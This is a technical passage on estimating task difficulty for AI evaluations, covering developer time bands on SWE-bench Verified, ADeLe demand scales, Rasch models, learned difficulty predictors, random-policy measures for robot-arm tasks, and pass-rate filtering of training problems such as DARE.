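METR estimates how long a task would take when nobody has finished it. Other evaluators estimate the difficulty of every task from its description and supporting files, before any person or AI system attempts it. This is much cheaper than paying people to do the work, and it covers tasks that nobody could finish. The estimates can come from people, a language model with a scoring guide, or a statistical model trained on earlier agents' results.

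### Time bands from software developers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from open-source Python projects. An agent gets a bug report and the project's code, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI recruited 93 developers to review 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, with three developers on each task (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). They mainly looked for vague bug reports and tests that would reject a valid fix.

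OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* also asked the developers to rate difficulty by estimating how long an experienced engineer would need to understand the problem, arrive at a solution and write it. The choices were under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. The developers had to assume that the engineer had already spent a few hours getting to know the code and, if a report was too vague to act on, that someone had clarified what it required.

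OpenAI used these bands to check whether GPT-4o solved more of the new set (33.2%) than of the original benchmark (16%) only because the new set had easier tasks. When OpenAI averaged the results of several agents, success rates were also higher within each band, as expected if the developers had removed impossible tasks at every level of difficulty. The instruction about vague reports made this check possible, because an impossible task with a tiny fix still counted as a 15-minute task, so removing it raised the success rate in the easiest band.

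The developers had studied the project's own fix before they estimated the time, which probably made many problems look easier than they would to an engineer who still had to find the cause. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that METR had engineers do four tasks rated at under 15 minutes. The tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of about 33. Four tasks are too few to measure the error precisely, and it is unclear how well the engineers knew the code. The tenfold spread within one band is more troubling than a uniform underestimate would be, because the ratings treat those tasks as equally hard. If every estimate were too low by the same factor, comparisons between systems would not suffer.

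Brand and Denain also found that the average fix grows with the band, from 5 changed lines in the lowest to 14 in the next and 50 in the third. This is weak support for the ratings, because the developers could see the fix and some of the examples in their instructions mentioned the size of the change.

The evidence on how far the developers agreed about difficulty is only indirect. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) analysed their other judgements but left out their time estimates, which had played no part in filtering out flawed tasks. It used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance. Alpha was between 0.2 and 0.25 for whether a bug report was clear and 0.41 for whether the tests were fair, well below the usual minimum of about 0.67. Seven researchers then applied the same guide to 840 other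 tasks. After seven weeks and about 882 hours of work, their agreement had never exceeded that minimum, and it was lower on projects they did not know. Developers may agree more about time than about clarity, but these results are no reason to assume so.

The bands are also coarse. Of the 500 tasks, 196 are in the lowest band, 259 in the next, 42 in the third and only 3 in the highest, even though OpenAI included as many tasks from the top two bands as it could. Two tasks drawn at random therefore have a 43% chance of sharing a band, in which case the ratings cannot rank them. A task can also be hard for reasons that the time estimate doesn't capture, as with the 12 small fixes that none of the 19 agents in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data completed.

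### Demand scales that a model applies

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, replaced the single time estimate with 18 scales, each for something a task can demand. Eleven concern cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five concern fields of knowledge. The remaining two measure how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person. They call the ratings ADeLe, for annotated demand levels.

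Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, and a written guide describes every level with three examples. According to *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, level 1 on most of the knowledge scales covers what people learn in elementary school, level 3 high school, and level 5 graduate study or beyond.

GPT-4o applied the 18 human-written guides to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. As a check, five people rated a sample of the questions. Their agreement with one another averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. This figure isn't comparable with the ones for SWE-bench, which use Krippendorff's alpha, a different index. The five then settled on a consensus rating for each question in the sample, and GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86. Zhou and colleagues stress that there are no true levels to check the ratings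 against, and that human ratings are not a gold standard either.

GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models they evaluated. Its answers could not change the ratings, but it might misunderstand a question and so both rate it and answer it wrongly. The ratings predicted GPT-4o's results better than any other model's, but only by a tiny margin, so any such effect was probably small.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher. They fit a logistic curve to the model's results and define its ability as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. METR's time horizon uses the same logic, with minutes instead of demand levels. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would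 lower its average below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change.

ADeLe includes only text questions, and few of them require much spatial reasoning or understanding of other people's minds. It also has too few very hard questions to show where the best models fail, since those models still answer many level-5 questions correctly.

### The Rasch model

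Demand levels describe what a task requires, but they don't directly measure how often agents fail it. To predict failure, researchers use past results to identify which tasks were hard, then train a predictor to recognise such tasks from their descriptions.

Raw success rates are a poor measure of which tasks proved hard, because different agents attempted different tasks. Item response theory, which the critique of METR's 80% horizons used, deals with this by estimating the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. Its simplest version is the *Rasch model*, which Georg Rasch published in 1960. The probability that agent $a$ succeeds on task $t$ is

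$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_a - \beta_t),$$

where $\theta_a$ is the agent's ability, $\beta_t$ is the task's difficulty and $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in METR's curve. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if it is one unit lower, 27%.

Suppose that only strong agents, with an ability of 2, attempted task X, and only weak agents, with an ability of −1, attempted task Y. If half the attempts on each task succeeded, the model gives X a difficulty of 2 and Y a difficulty of −1, despite their equal success rates. An agent with an ability of 0 would solve X about 12% of the time and Y about 73% of the time.

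METR's curve bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, while the Rasch model estimates difficulty entirely from the agents' results. Only the gap between ability and difficulty affects the predicted chance of success, so the scale has no natural zero, and researchers usually set the average ability to 0. Adding stronger agents to the data would then shift every difficulty down.

The Rasch model also assumes that if one task is harder than another for one agent, it is harder for every agent. An agent that is good at mathematics but bad at using websites breaks this assumption, so its results will deviate from the model's predictions. ADeLe's separate scales can represent such an agent, but they require 18 numbers per task instead of one.

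### Predicting the difficulty of agent tasks

Krsteski and Meyer fitted the Rasch model to results from 17 agent benchmarks in areas including coding, mathematics, web navigation, cybersecurity and office work. Their main analysis includes 5,230 tasks and 497 agents. Each agent combines a language model with a *scaffold*, the software through which the model acts.

They then tried to predict the fitted difficulties using only information that exists before a run. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a description of the task, its environment and the available actions, and had it write out its reasoning in up to 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then went through this text and assigned probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point. From these probabilities they calculated the entropy,

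$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is zero when the model is certain what comes next, and rises as more continuations become plausible. The idea is that reasoning about a hard task should contain more points of uncertainty.

The full predictor uses entropy from five small models and measures how much they disagree. It also uses facts about the benchmark and the structure of the description, along with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A linear regression combines all of these. Krsteski and Meyer report how well the predicted order of the tasks matches the fitted order, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for guesses:

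| Information used | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embeddings | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy from one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| Everything combined | 0.399 | 0.225 |

A benchmark counted as familiar if the training data included other tasks from it, and as unseen if the training data included none. In a separate test of regression methods, the same kind of predictor ordered 68% of task pairs correctly on familiar benchmarks and 60% on unseen ones, where chance would give 50%.

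Predictions with these correlations would remove little noise from an evaluation. If the figures are treated as ordinary correlations, the predictions account for about 16% of the variance between tasks on familiar benchmarks (0.399) and about 5% on unseen ones (0.225). In Miller's example, where success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, only a third of the total variance lies between tasks, so the predictions would remove about 5% of the total on familiar benchmarks and less than 2% on unseen ones. At best, an evaluator could get the same precision with 95 tasks instead of 100, and only if the tasks that were hard for earlier agents are also hard for the new system.

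The predictor gave two tasks from SWE-bench Verified the same difficulty, 0.05 on a scale where 0 is average for the benchmark, but agents solved one 72% of the time and the other only 9% of the time. OpenAI had audited both tasks, flagging the harder one because its description left out necessary information and discussing the easier one as a case of contamination, meaning that models had probably been trained on the task or its solution. Krsteski and Meyer suggest using such gaps between predicted and actual difficulty to find faulty tasks. Two examples can't show how reliable that would be, and the method also requires running agents on the tasks.

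As the 0.05 illustrates, these difficulty scores also can't be compared across benchmarks. Krsteski and Meyer rescaled difficulty within each benchmark, so an average task scores about 0 whether the benchmark is easy or hard. If one system worked on tasks from an easy benchmark and another from a hard one, the scores would not correct for the difference.

The main advantage of a trained predictor is that it uses fewer tokens than running the tasks. For a benchmark of 100 tasks, Krsteski and Meyer assume that measuring difficulty directly would take ten runs per task at 100,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens. Their predictor needs about 4 million, 25 times fewer, excluding the earlier runs that supplied its training data. Compared with one run per task, the predictor uses only 2.5 times fewer tokens, and the single run may be more informative. If success rates are evenly spread, single-run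 results from a reference agent that matches the evaluated system have a correlation of about 0.58 with the system's true rates. The predictor makes most sense when even one run per task would take too much compute, or when a designer is choosing among tasks that are not yet ready to run.

### Why a high AUC can mislead

Researchers often judge predictors by *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Perfect predictions score 1 and random guesses score 0.5.

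A prediction combines the agent's ability with the task's difficulty, but knowing the ability alone is often enough for a good score. Suppose a strong agent solves 80 of 100 tasks and a weak agent solves 20 of the same 100. A predictor that treats every task as equally hard gives the strong agent a higher chance of success each time. If we pick one success and one failure at random, there is a 64% chance that the success belongs to the strong agent and the failure to the weak one, and a 32% chance that both belong to the same agent, which is a tie. Ties count half, so the predictor has an AUC of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 without using any information about the tasks.

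Krsteski and Meyer found the same effect in their data. Using the fitted abilities and the same difficulty for every task gave an AUC of 0.715. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty raised this to 0.806, even though these averages can't rank tasks within a benchmark. Using the fitted difficulties gave 0.937. They therefore rescale difficulty within each benchmark and report rank correlations.

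The problem is smaller for ADeLe because Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model, so differences in ability between models could not raise the AUC. A constant prediction would score 0.5, and the predictors averaged 0.84 on familiar benchmarks and 0.75 on unseen ones. Differences between benchmarks could still account for some of this performance. The predictors learn from the evaluated model's own results, so their predictions are not difficulty anchors, although the demand levels they take as input are.

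### Using the solution as well as the description

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) studied four coding benchmarks and gave its predictor more information than the task description. Claude Opus 4.6 read each task's description, tests and reference solution, and scored features such as the complexity of the fix. GPT-5.4 explored the task's files without attempting the task. The predictor combined these scores with an embedding of the task and its solution.

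Ge and colleagues report AUC, but they compare it with a baseline that uses only each agent's average success rate. Since they also trained and tested each predictor within a single benchmark, the gain over the baseline has to come from information about the tasks:

| Benchmark | Baseline | Predictor | Fitted difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
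| GSO (making code faster) | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The last column comes from a Rasch model fitted to all the results, including those the predictor had to predict, so it is roughly the best possible score. The predictor closes 54% of the gap between the baseline and that score on SWE-bench Verified and 30% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On benchmarks it had not trained on, the model-scored features alone did best, raising AUC from 0.571 to 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and from 0.637 to 0.743 on GSO.

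Ge and colleagues combined data from several benchmarks by modeling each agent's ability as the sum of two numbers, one for the language model and one for the scaffold. Few agents appear on more than one leaderboard, but many models and scaffolds do, and these shared parts put the benchmarks on a common scale. The resulting difficulties can be compared across benchmarks, unlike Krsteski and Meyer's rescaled scores.

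The extra materials clearly improved prediction on some benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, AUC rose from 0.786 with features a model scored from the description alone to 0.845 with features scored from all the materials. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it rose only from 0.789 to 0.799. The extra materials may partly explain why embeddings worked better for Ge and colleagues than for Krsteski and Meyer, who did not include solutions. But the two papers' headline figures do not show which method predicts difficulty better, because AUC and rank correlation measure different things.

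A difficulty anchor can legitimately be based on a reference solution, since the solution exists before the run. But many tasks outside benchmarks have none. When a customer writes to a support desk, for example, nobody yet knows the answer, so a predictor would have only the message and the account records.

### Difficulty without a particular model

Fan and colleagues, who object to tying difficulty to one model, offer a definition meant to avoid this. They describe a solution as a series of steps, each of which applies a skill $\kappa$ in a scenario $\sigma$. A step is difficult if the scenario is rare or if the skill is an unusual one to need there. In slightly simplified notation, the difficulty of a solution with $L$ steps is

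$$D_{\text{ref}} = \sum_{t=1}^{L} d_{\text{ref}}(t), \qquad d_{\text{ref}}(t) = -\log p_{\text{ref}}(\sigma_t) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(\kappa_t \mid \sigma_t).$$

The probabilities come from a reference distribution, which is supposed to reflect how common each scenario and skill is in the world at large. Replacing them with one model's own probabilities gives $d_{\text{model}}(t)$, the difficulty of the step for that model. Fan and colleagues define the model's weakness as its excess difficulty, added up over the steps where there is any:

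$$\text{weakness} = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \max\big(0,\ d_{\text{model}}(t) - d_{\text{ref}}(t)\big).$$

For example, suppose an agent must repair a damaged database and then write a report. The reference distribution gives the damaged database a probability of 1/8 and the necessary repair command 1/4. With base-2 logarithms, these contribute 3 and 2 units of difficulty, so the repair has a difficulty of 5. A model that gives the command a probability of only 1/32 has a difficulty of 3 + 5 = 8 for the repair, which is 3 more than the reference. If the report has a difficulty of 4 for the reference and 2 for the model, it adds nothing to the model's weakness because the model finds it easier. The weakness is therefore 3, although the whole task is only 1 unit harder for the model (10 compared with 9). The measure helps locate a model's problems, but it can't replace an adjusted score, which also has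 to count strengths.

An evaluator would have to set the list of steps in advance, because taking it from the evaluated system's run would bring back the problem with run length. Fan and colleagues avoid that problem by deriving the expected steps from the environment.

Estimating the reference probabilities is harder. Fan and colleagues suggest that an AI research agent could do it by searching the web, but in their experiments they measure difficulty by pass rates. They repeatedly modified tasks by adding steps or by substituting rarer scenarios and skills. One modification lowered Claude Opus 5's pass rate by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points, depending on the kind of change. With larger modifications, the pass rates of three models fell to zero within 15 rounds. This supports the claim that length and rarity make tasks harder, but it doesn't show that the formula can rank two unrelated tasks.

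Their choice of starting tasks also depended on model behaviour, because they kept only tasks that Claude Opus 5 failed at least half the time. This matters little for their purpose of producing hard training tasks, but an evaluator who wanted a neutral sample would need to choose tasks another way.

### What the predictors inherit from earlier agents

A predictor trained on old results gives a fixed measure of task difficulty for a new system if the evaluator stops updating it and excludes the new system's results from the training data. The new system then cannot change the predictions by working slowly or annoying a customer. But the predictions still reflect what earlier agents found hard, and the systems being compared may share few of those agents' weaknesses.

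Suppose earlier agents read screenshots badly, so the predictor predicts a 30% success rate on tasks with screenshots and 70% on all others. Two new systems, A and B, both read screenshots well and solve 70% of each kind. If A gets only tasks with screenshots and B gets only the others, A's adjusted score (actual minus predicted success rate) is +40 points and B's is 0, although they are equally good. Neither system influenced the predictions, but the predictions are out of date, and the error favours whichever system got more of the tasks that have become easier. Giving both systems the same tasks, or assigning tasks at random, prevents this bias.

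New results can reveal such a shift, but refitting a Rasch model changes the scale, so an evaluator who refits it should recalculate every system's adjusted score with the new difficulties. Zhou and colleagues object to item response theory because its estimates depend on which systems are in the data, and the population of AI systems changes every few months. ADeLe's levels stay the same when new systems appear, although a new rating model could assign different levels.

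An evaluator who leaves out the evaluated system may also need to leave out other agents built on the same language model. Krsteski and Meyer's 497 agents use only 216 language models, so many share a model with another agent. If an evaluator removes one agent but keeps three others built on the same model, that model's particular failures still affect which tasks count as hard.

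## Success rates of a random or frozen policy: robot arms and model training

Trained predictors estimate difficulty without running anything on the new task. A reference policy is more direct: the evaluator runs it many times from the task's initial state and counts the failures. If the policy succeeds in $k$ of $m$ runs, the estimated difficulty is

$$\hat d(s_0) = 1 - \frac{k}{m},$$

or one minus the estimated reference value. For a task that the policy fails half the time, the standard error of this estimate is 0.18 after 8 runs and 0.06 after 64.

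The policy can be very crude. Robotics researchers have used neural networks with random weights, and developers of language models use a frozen copy of an existing model. (UN Regulation 157, the subject of the next section, writes a reference driver into law.)

### Random policies

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, using a reward that measures how well each attempt went. Researchers comparing training methods want to know how hard their test environments are, but a difficulty measurement based on one training method would reflect that method's strengths. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) avoid this by not training the networks they test in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*. They give a small network random weights, let it control the environment for 20 episodes (complete attempts), and record its average score. They repeat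 this with 10,000 networks for each of three network designs.

In CartPole, where the policy must balance a pole on a moving cart, more than 3% of the simplest random networks solved the task. If a share $p$ of random networks can solve an environment, the chance that at least one of $N$ does so is $1-(1-p)^N$. With $p = 0.03$, a set of 100 random networks has about a 95% chance of including one that solves the task. Oller and colleagues conclude that CartPole is too easy to test sophisticated methods.

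MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, is at the other extreme. When the networks included bias terms (constants added to each neuron's input), at least 99.9% of them got the lowest possible score, −200. Without bias terms, the top 0.1% scored about −149 or better. Whether the reference policy's scores could show differences therefore depended on a minor design choice.

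Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, condense results like these into a single number. Their *policy information capacity*, or PIC, measures how much a random policy's weights $\Theta$ reveal about the total reward $R$ of an episode:

$$\text{PIC} = H(R) - E_{\theta}\big[H(R \mid \Theta = \theta)\big].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the same measure of uncertainty that Krsteski and Meyer apply to a model's next token. The first term is the uncertainty about the reward before the policy is known, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains once it is known. A high PIC indicates an easy task because the reward depends strongly on the choice of policy, which should help a training method tell better policies from worse ones.

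*Policy-optimal information capacity*, or POIC, replaces the reward with a yes-or-no variable $O$ for whether the episode went optimally:

$$\text{POIC} = H(O) - E_{\theta}\big[H(O \mid \Theta = \theta)\big], \qquad P(O=1) = e^{(R - R_{\max})/\eta}.$$

An episode with the maximum reward $R_{\max}$ always counts as optimal, and any other episode counts as optimal with a probability that falls as its reward drops. The temperature $\eta$ sets how fast that probability falls. Furuta and colleagues choose the $\eta$ that maximizes POIC.

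Across 12 standard environments, POIC had a correlation of 0.807 with the average scores of many trained agents, compared with 0.372 for the variance of the random policies' rewards. With only 12 environments, the 95% confidence interval for POIC's correlation is roughly 0.43 to 0.94. A simpler score based on how well random policies did had a correlation of 0.139 with the trained agents' scores. The plain success rate of a random policy would therefore be a poor basis for comparing trained systems.

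### Six robot-arm tasks with a known order

Nobody knows for certain whether balancing a pole is harder than making a simulated cheetah run, so a correlation across such unrelated environments can hide errors. *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) uses a set of similar tasks whose order of difficulty can be established separately. In each task, a simulated arm on a flat surface must bring its tip to a target. One arm has a single 1-metre link, another has a single 1.65-metre link, and the third has two links of 0.95 and 0.70 metres. Each arm is tested with two kinds of reward. The dense reward penalises distance from the target and effort at every step, while the sparse reward is −1 at every step unless the tip is within 5 centimetres of the target.

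The independent ranking comes mainly from robot control theory. An arm with more joints is harder to control because the joints affect one another's motion. Longer links also magnify errors. If each joint angle is off by at most a small amount $\epsilon$, the error at the tip is at most

$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} i\, l_i,$$

where $l_i$ is the length of link $i$, counting from the base. The bound is $1.00\epsilon$ for the short arm, $1.65\epsilon$ for the long one and $0.95\epsilon + 2 \times 0.70\epsilon = 2.35\epsilon$ for the two-link arm, although the last two have the same total length. Earlier work on reinforcement learning also suggests that sparse rewards make a task harder, since a policy gets no hint that it is getting closer.

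Nkhumise and colleagues checked this ranking by training agents with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm. With dense rewards, the agents learned fastest on the short arm and slowest on the two-link arm. With sparse rewards, they took longer on every arm and solved the two-link task only when the researchers added a technique that let agents also learn from failed attempts. Even then, training took much longer than for the single-link arms.

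The researchers then ran 10,000 random policies on each task and calculated both measures. Higher values are supposed to mean easier tasks:

| Reward | Arm | PIC | POIC (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | One link, 1.00 m | 4.005 | 2.63 |
| Dense | One link, 1.65 m | 4.153 | 4.11 |
| Dense | Two links | 4.200 | 0.73 |
| Sparse | One link, 1.00 m | 0.085 | 1.96 |
| Sparse | One link, 1.65 m | 0.071 | 1.20 |
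| Sparse | Two links | 0.046 | 0.95 |

Both measures rank the three tasks correctly when rewards are sparse. When rewards are dense, PIC reverses the correct order and rates the two-link arm as the easiest. POIC correctly rates the two-link arm as the hardest but rates the long single link as easier than the short one. POIC also rates the two-link arm as easier with sparse rewards than with dense ones, although trained agents found the dense version easier. When the researchers put an obstacle in the two-link arm's workspace, agents learned more slowly, yet POIC rose to 21.3 thousandths, about 29 times its value without the obstacle.

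The differences are statistically significant, so sampling noise doesn't explain these errors. The researchers report that other network designs and weight distributions gave the same results. They suggest that random weights mostly produce bad policies because good ones occupy a tiny part of the space of possible weights, and that random policies never explore or learn as a trained agent does.

The way PIC is calculated may also contribute. Nkhumise and colleagues sorted rewards into 100,000 bins but ran each policy for only 500 episodes. With dense rewards, almost every episode has a slightly different total, so a policy's 500 results fall into nearly 500 different bins whether or not its weights affect the reward. In natural logarithms, the estimated entropy within each policy is therefore close to $\log 500 \approx 6.2$, while the entropy across all policies can be as high as $\log 100{,}000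 \approx 11.5$. PIC could then be as high as 5.3 even if the weights had no influence, and its values for the dense tasks are all around 4. The problem is largely absent in sparse tasks, which have only 51 possible totals, from −50 to 0, and PIC ranked those tasks correctly. This would not explain POIC's errors, because POIC doesn't use bins.

The simplest analysis, plotting the random policies' average scores, did better than either formula. The scores varied less for the two-link arm than for the single-link arms, and very little with sparse rewards. Both results fit the true order of difficulty. But the plots did not distinguish between the two single-link arms or give a numerical measure of difficulty.

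All these results describe environments rather than individual tasks, because the arm and target start in new random positions in every episode. Some dense-reward episodes went almost perfectly because the tip happened to start near the target. To get an anchor for one task, an evaluator has to fix the starting positions and rerun the policy from them.

### Why rare success carries little information

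Suppose a share $q$ of random policies always solve a task and the rest never do. Knowing the policy then removes all uncertainty, so PIC and POIC both equal the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. This is one bit at $q = 0.5$, 0.011 bits at $q = 0.001$, and 0.0015 bits at $q = 0.0001$. Hard tasks therefore all score just above zero, where small estimation errors can change their order. In a sample of 10,000 random policies, a task that one in ten thousand can solve would show no successes 37% of the time.

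The entropy is also the same for $q$ and $1-q$, so a task that 99.9% of random policies solve gets the same 0.011 bits as a task that 0.1% solve. PIC would class both as very hard. A plain failure rate at least distinguishes them.

### Sorting training problems by a frozen model's pass rate

Developers of language models, by contrast, measure pass rates to choose training problems. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, none scores above the average, so there is nothing to reinforce. Developers therefore often run a frozen model on each problem first and discard the problems it always fails or always solves.

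*Big-Math* (2025), a dataset of about 250,000 mathematics problems by Albalak and colleagues, gives the pass rate of Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, over 64 attempts at each problem. The model solved 28.6% of the problems more than 80% of the time, and 36.5% of them less than 20% of the time. It solved almost none of the problems from two competition collections, Omni-MATH and HARP. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reused these pass rates 17 months later, labelling questions as easy if Llama had succeeded in more than about 77% of its attempts and hard if it had succeeded in fewer than about 19%. The labels provide a fixed reference for difficulty for any model evaluated since.

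Other developers use far fewer runs. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) describes running a model five times per problem, just before reinforcement learning, and keeping problems with a pass rate above zero and up to 40%, which means one or two successes. A problem with a true pass rate of 60% would be kept 31% of the time, and one with a true rate of 2% would be dropped 90% of the time. A developer with plenty of problems can tolerate such mistakes, but an evaluator who used the same five runs to grade difficulty would put many tasks in the wrong group.

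### Floor and ceiling effects

A *floor effect* occurs when the reference policy fails so often that harder and easier tasks look the same. Suppose it has a true success rate of 2% on one task and 0.2% on another. The chances that eight runs show no success are

$$0.98^8 \approx 0.85 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.998^8 \approx 0.98.$$

Both tasks will usually get an estimated difficulty of 1, although the policy succeeds ten times as often on the first. Eight failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level, so they don't show that a task is very hard. The *ceiling effect* is the same problem with easy tasks. The policy will succeed in all eight attempts 85% of the time on a task with a 98% success rate, and 98% of the time on a task with a 99.8% success rate.

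Adding runs only slowly reduces the chance of seeing no successes. With 64 runs, an evaluator would still see none 27% of the time on the task with a 2% success rate, and 88% of the time on the task with a 0.2% rate. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the evaluator needs 149 runs on the first task and about 1,500 on the second.

Even if the reference's success rates of 2% on the first task and 0.2% on the second were exact, subtracting them would barely correct for the large difference in difficulty. Suppose a much stronger system solves the first task 60% of the time. In the Rasch model, the two tasks differ in difficulty by the gap between the reference's log-odds of success, so the stronger system should solve the second about 13% of the time. If one copy of this system gets a hundred tasks like the first and another copy gets a hundred like the second, their adjusted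 scores will be about +58 and +13 points, even though the copies are equally good. An evaluator with enough runs could correct for the difference in difficulty by comparing the copies on the Rasch scale, or by grouping tasks with similar reference values.

Running a second, stronger reference policy is often a better use of computing time than running the weaker one hundreds more times. If the stronger policy has success rates of 30% and 4% on the same two tasks, eight runs give a 94% chance of at least one success on the first task and a 28% chance on the second. The stronger policy will also solve many easy tasks every time, so the evaluator still needs the weaker one to rank those. The evaluator should decide how to combine the two sets of results before seeing how the evaluated systems perform.

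*Magistral* (2025), a report on reasoning models from the French company Mistral AI, describes two rounds of difficulty filtering. The developers first sampled 16 solutions per problem from an existing model, Mistral Large 2, and removed problems that it never solved or solved too often. They then trained a stronger model on the remaining problems and used it to grade the entire original set again. According to the report, the first model alone would probably have discarded many difficult problems as unsolvable. The filtering reduced 501,000 problems to 38,000. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) instead runs both a weak and a strong model 16 times on each problem. It drops problems that the weak model solves at least 15 times and problems that the strong model consistently fails.

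That last rule is risky for an evaluator, because a problem that no reference solves may be very hard or broken. *P1-VL* (2026), which describes a model for physics olympiad problems, notes this ambiguity for problems with no success in 72 runs. Magistral's developers suspect the answer key and remove the problem if most of the stronger model's answers agree with one another but not with the key. Discarding every unsolved problem would be simpler and would treat all evaluated systems alike, but it would remove the tasks most likely to distinguish between the best systems.

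### DARE and stale estimates

A model changes during training, so pass rates measured on a frozen copy gradually become outdated. *Learning-Zone Energy* (2026) found that filtering problems once, before training, brought only small gains that levelled off as training went on. Some developers therefore repeat the filtering. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) filters the remaining problems again with intermediate versions of the model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) removes problems with pass rates of 0% or 100% after each pass through the data, but gives the hard ones a 10% chance of returning in case the model has since learned to solve them.

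The most detailed case against frozen estimates comes from *DARE*, a training method by Yang Zhou, Can Jin and colleagues that is unrelated to the software-repair paper of the same name. They trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and checked the difficulty estimates from several methods against the model's current failure rate over eight fresh runs. After about 40 training steps, the errors of all the existing methods began to grow. Some of these methods update their estimates during training, so a rate measured once at the start would probably do even worse.

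Running the current model on every problem at every step would be accurate but expensive. DARE instead reuses old attempts and gives more weight to those that the current model would be likely to produce. For each stored attempt $o_k$ at a problem $q$, it keeps the result $r_k$ (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and the probability that the model gave to that attempt at the time. The weight and the estimated difficulty are

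$$w_k = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(o_k \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(o_k \mid q)}, \qquad \hat d_q = \frac{\sum_k w_k (1-r_k)}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

DARE limits each weight to between $e^{-4}$ and $e^{4}$, or about 0.018 and 55, so that no single attempt has unlimited influence.

Suppose the model has eight stored attempts at a problem, four correct and four wrong. The raw failure rate is 0.5. If the current model is three times as likely as before to produce each of the correct attempts and half as likely to produce each of the wrong ones, the new estimate is

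$$\hat d_q = \frac{4 \times 0.5}{4 \times 3 + 4 \times 0.5} = \frac{2}{14} \approx 0.14.$$

The estimate is unreliable if one or two attempts carry most of the weight. DARE checks for this with the effective sample size, $(\sum w_k)^2 / \sum w_k^2$, which is about 5.3 here. If it falls below 3, as it did for about 11% of problems in a test, DARE uses a prediction based on similar problems instead.

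On 200 held-out problems, DARE's average error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the best rival method and 0.30 for the model's most recent stored failure rates without reweighting. Even a fresh set of eight runs had an error of 0.17, because eight runs are noisy. Reweighting doesn't remove the floor effect. If all the stored attempts at a problem failed, the formula gives a difficulty of 1 whatever the weights are.

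Better difficulty estimates made training faster but had less effect on final accuracy. When the researchers used the estimates only to choose problems of medium difficulty, accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, was 69.8% with DARE's estimates and also 69.8% with the model's own judgements of difficulty, which had an average error of 0.37. Random selection gave 67.4%. The full DARE method also rewards short solutions to easy problems and makes extra attempts at hard ones. It reached 67% on MATH-500 in 42 training steps, compared with 118 for random selection, and raised the average over five mathematics tests from 45.2% to 50.8%. Adding only the new difficulty estimates to ordinary training raised that average to 47.0%.

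### Training needs a moving measure, comparison a fixed one

DARE's argument against frozen estimates is sound for training, where the aim is to find problems that the model can solve some of the time. Difficulty in this sense depends on both the problem and the learner, so it should change as the learner improves. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) takes the idea further by letting an agent practise a goal for several episodes and defining the goal's difficulty as the agent's failure rate in the last few. A goal that the agent fails at first but quickly learns then counts as easy.

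The same definition would make comparisons between systems useless. Suppose system A solves a task 90% of the time and system B solves it 30% of the time. If each system's failure rate defines the difficulty, the task has a difficulty of 0.1 for A and 0.7 for B. If the evaluator then subtracts each system's own expected result from its actual results, every system's adjusted score averages zero, which removes the difference the evaluator wanted to measure.

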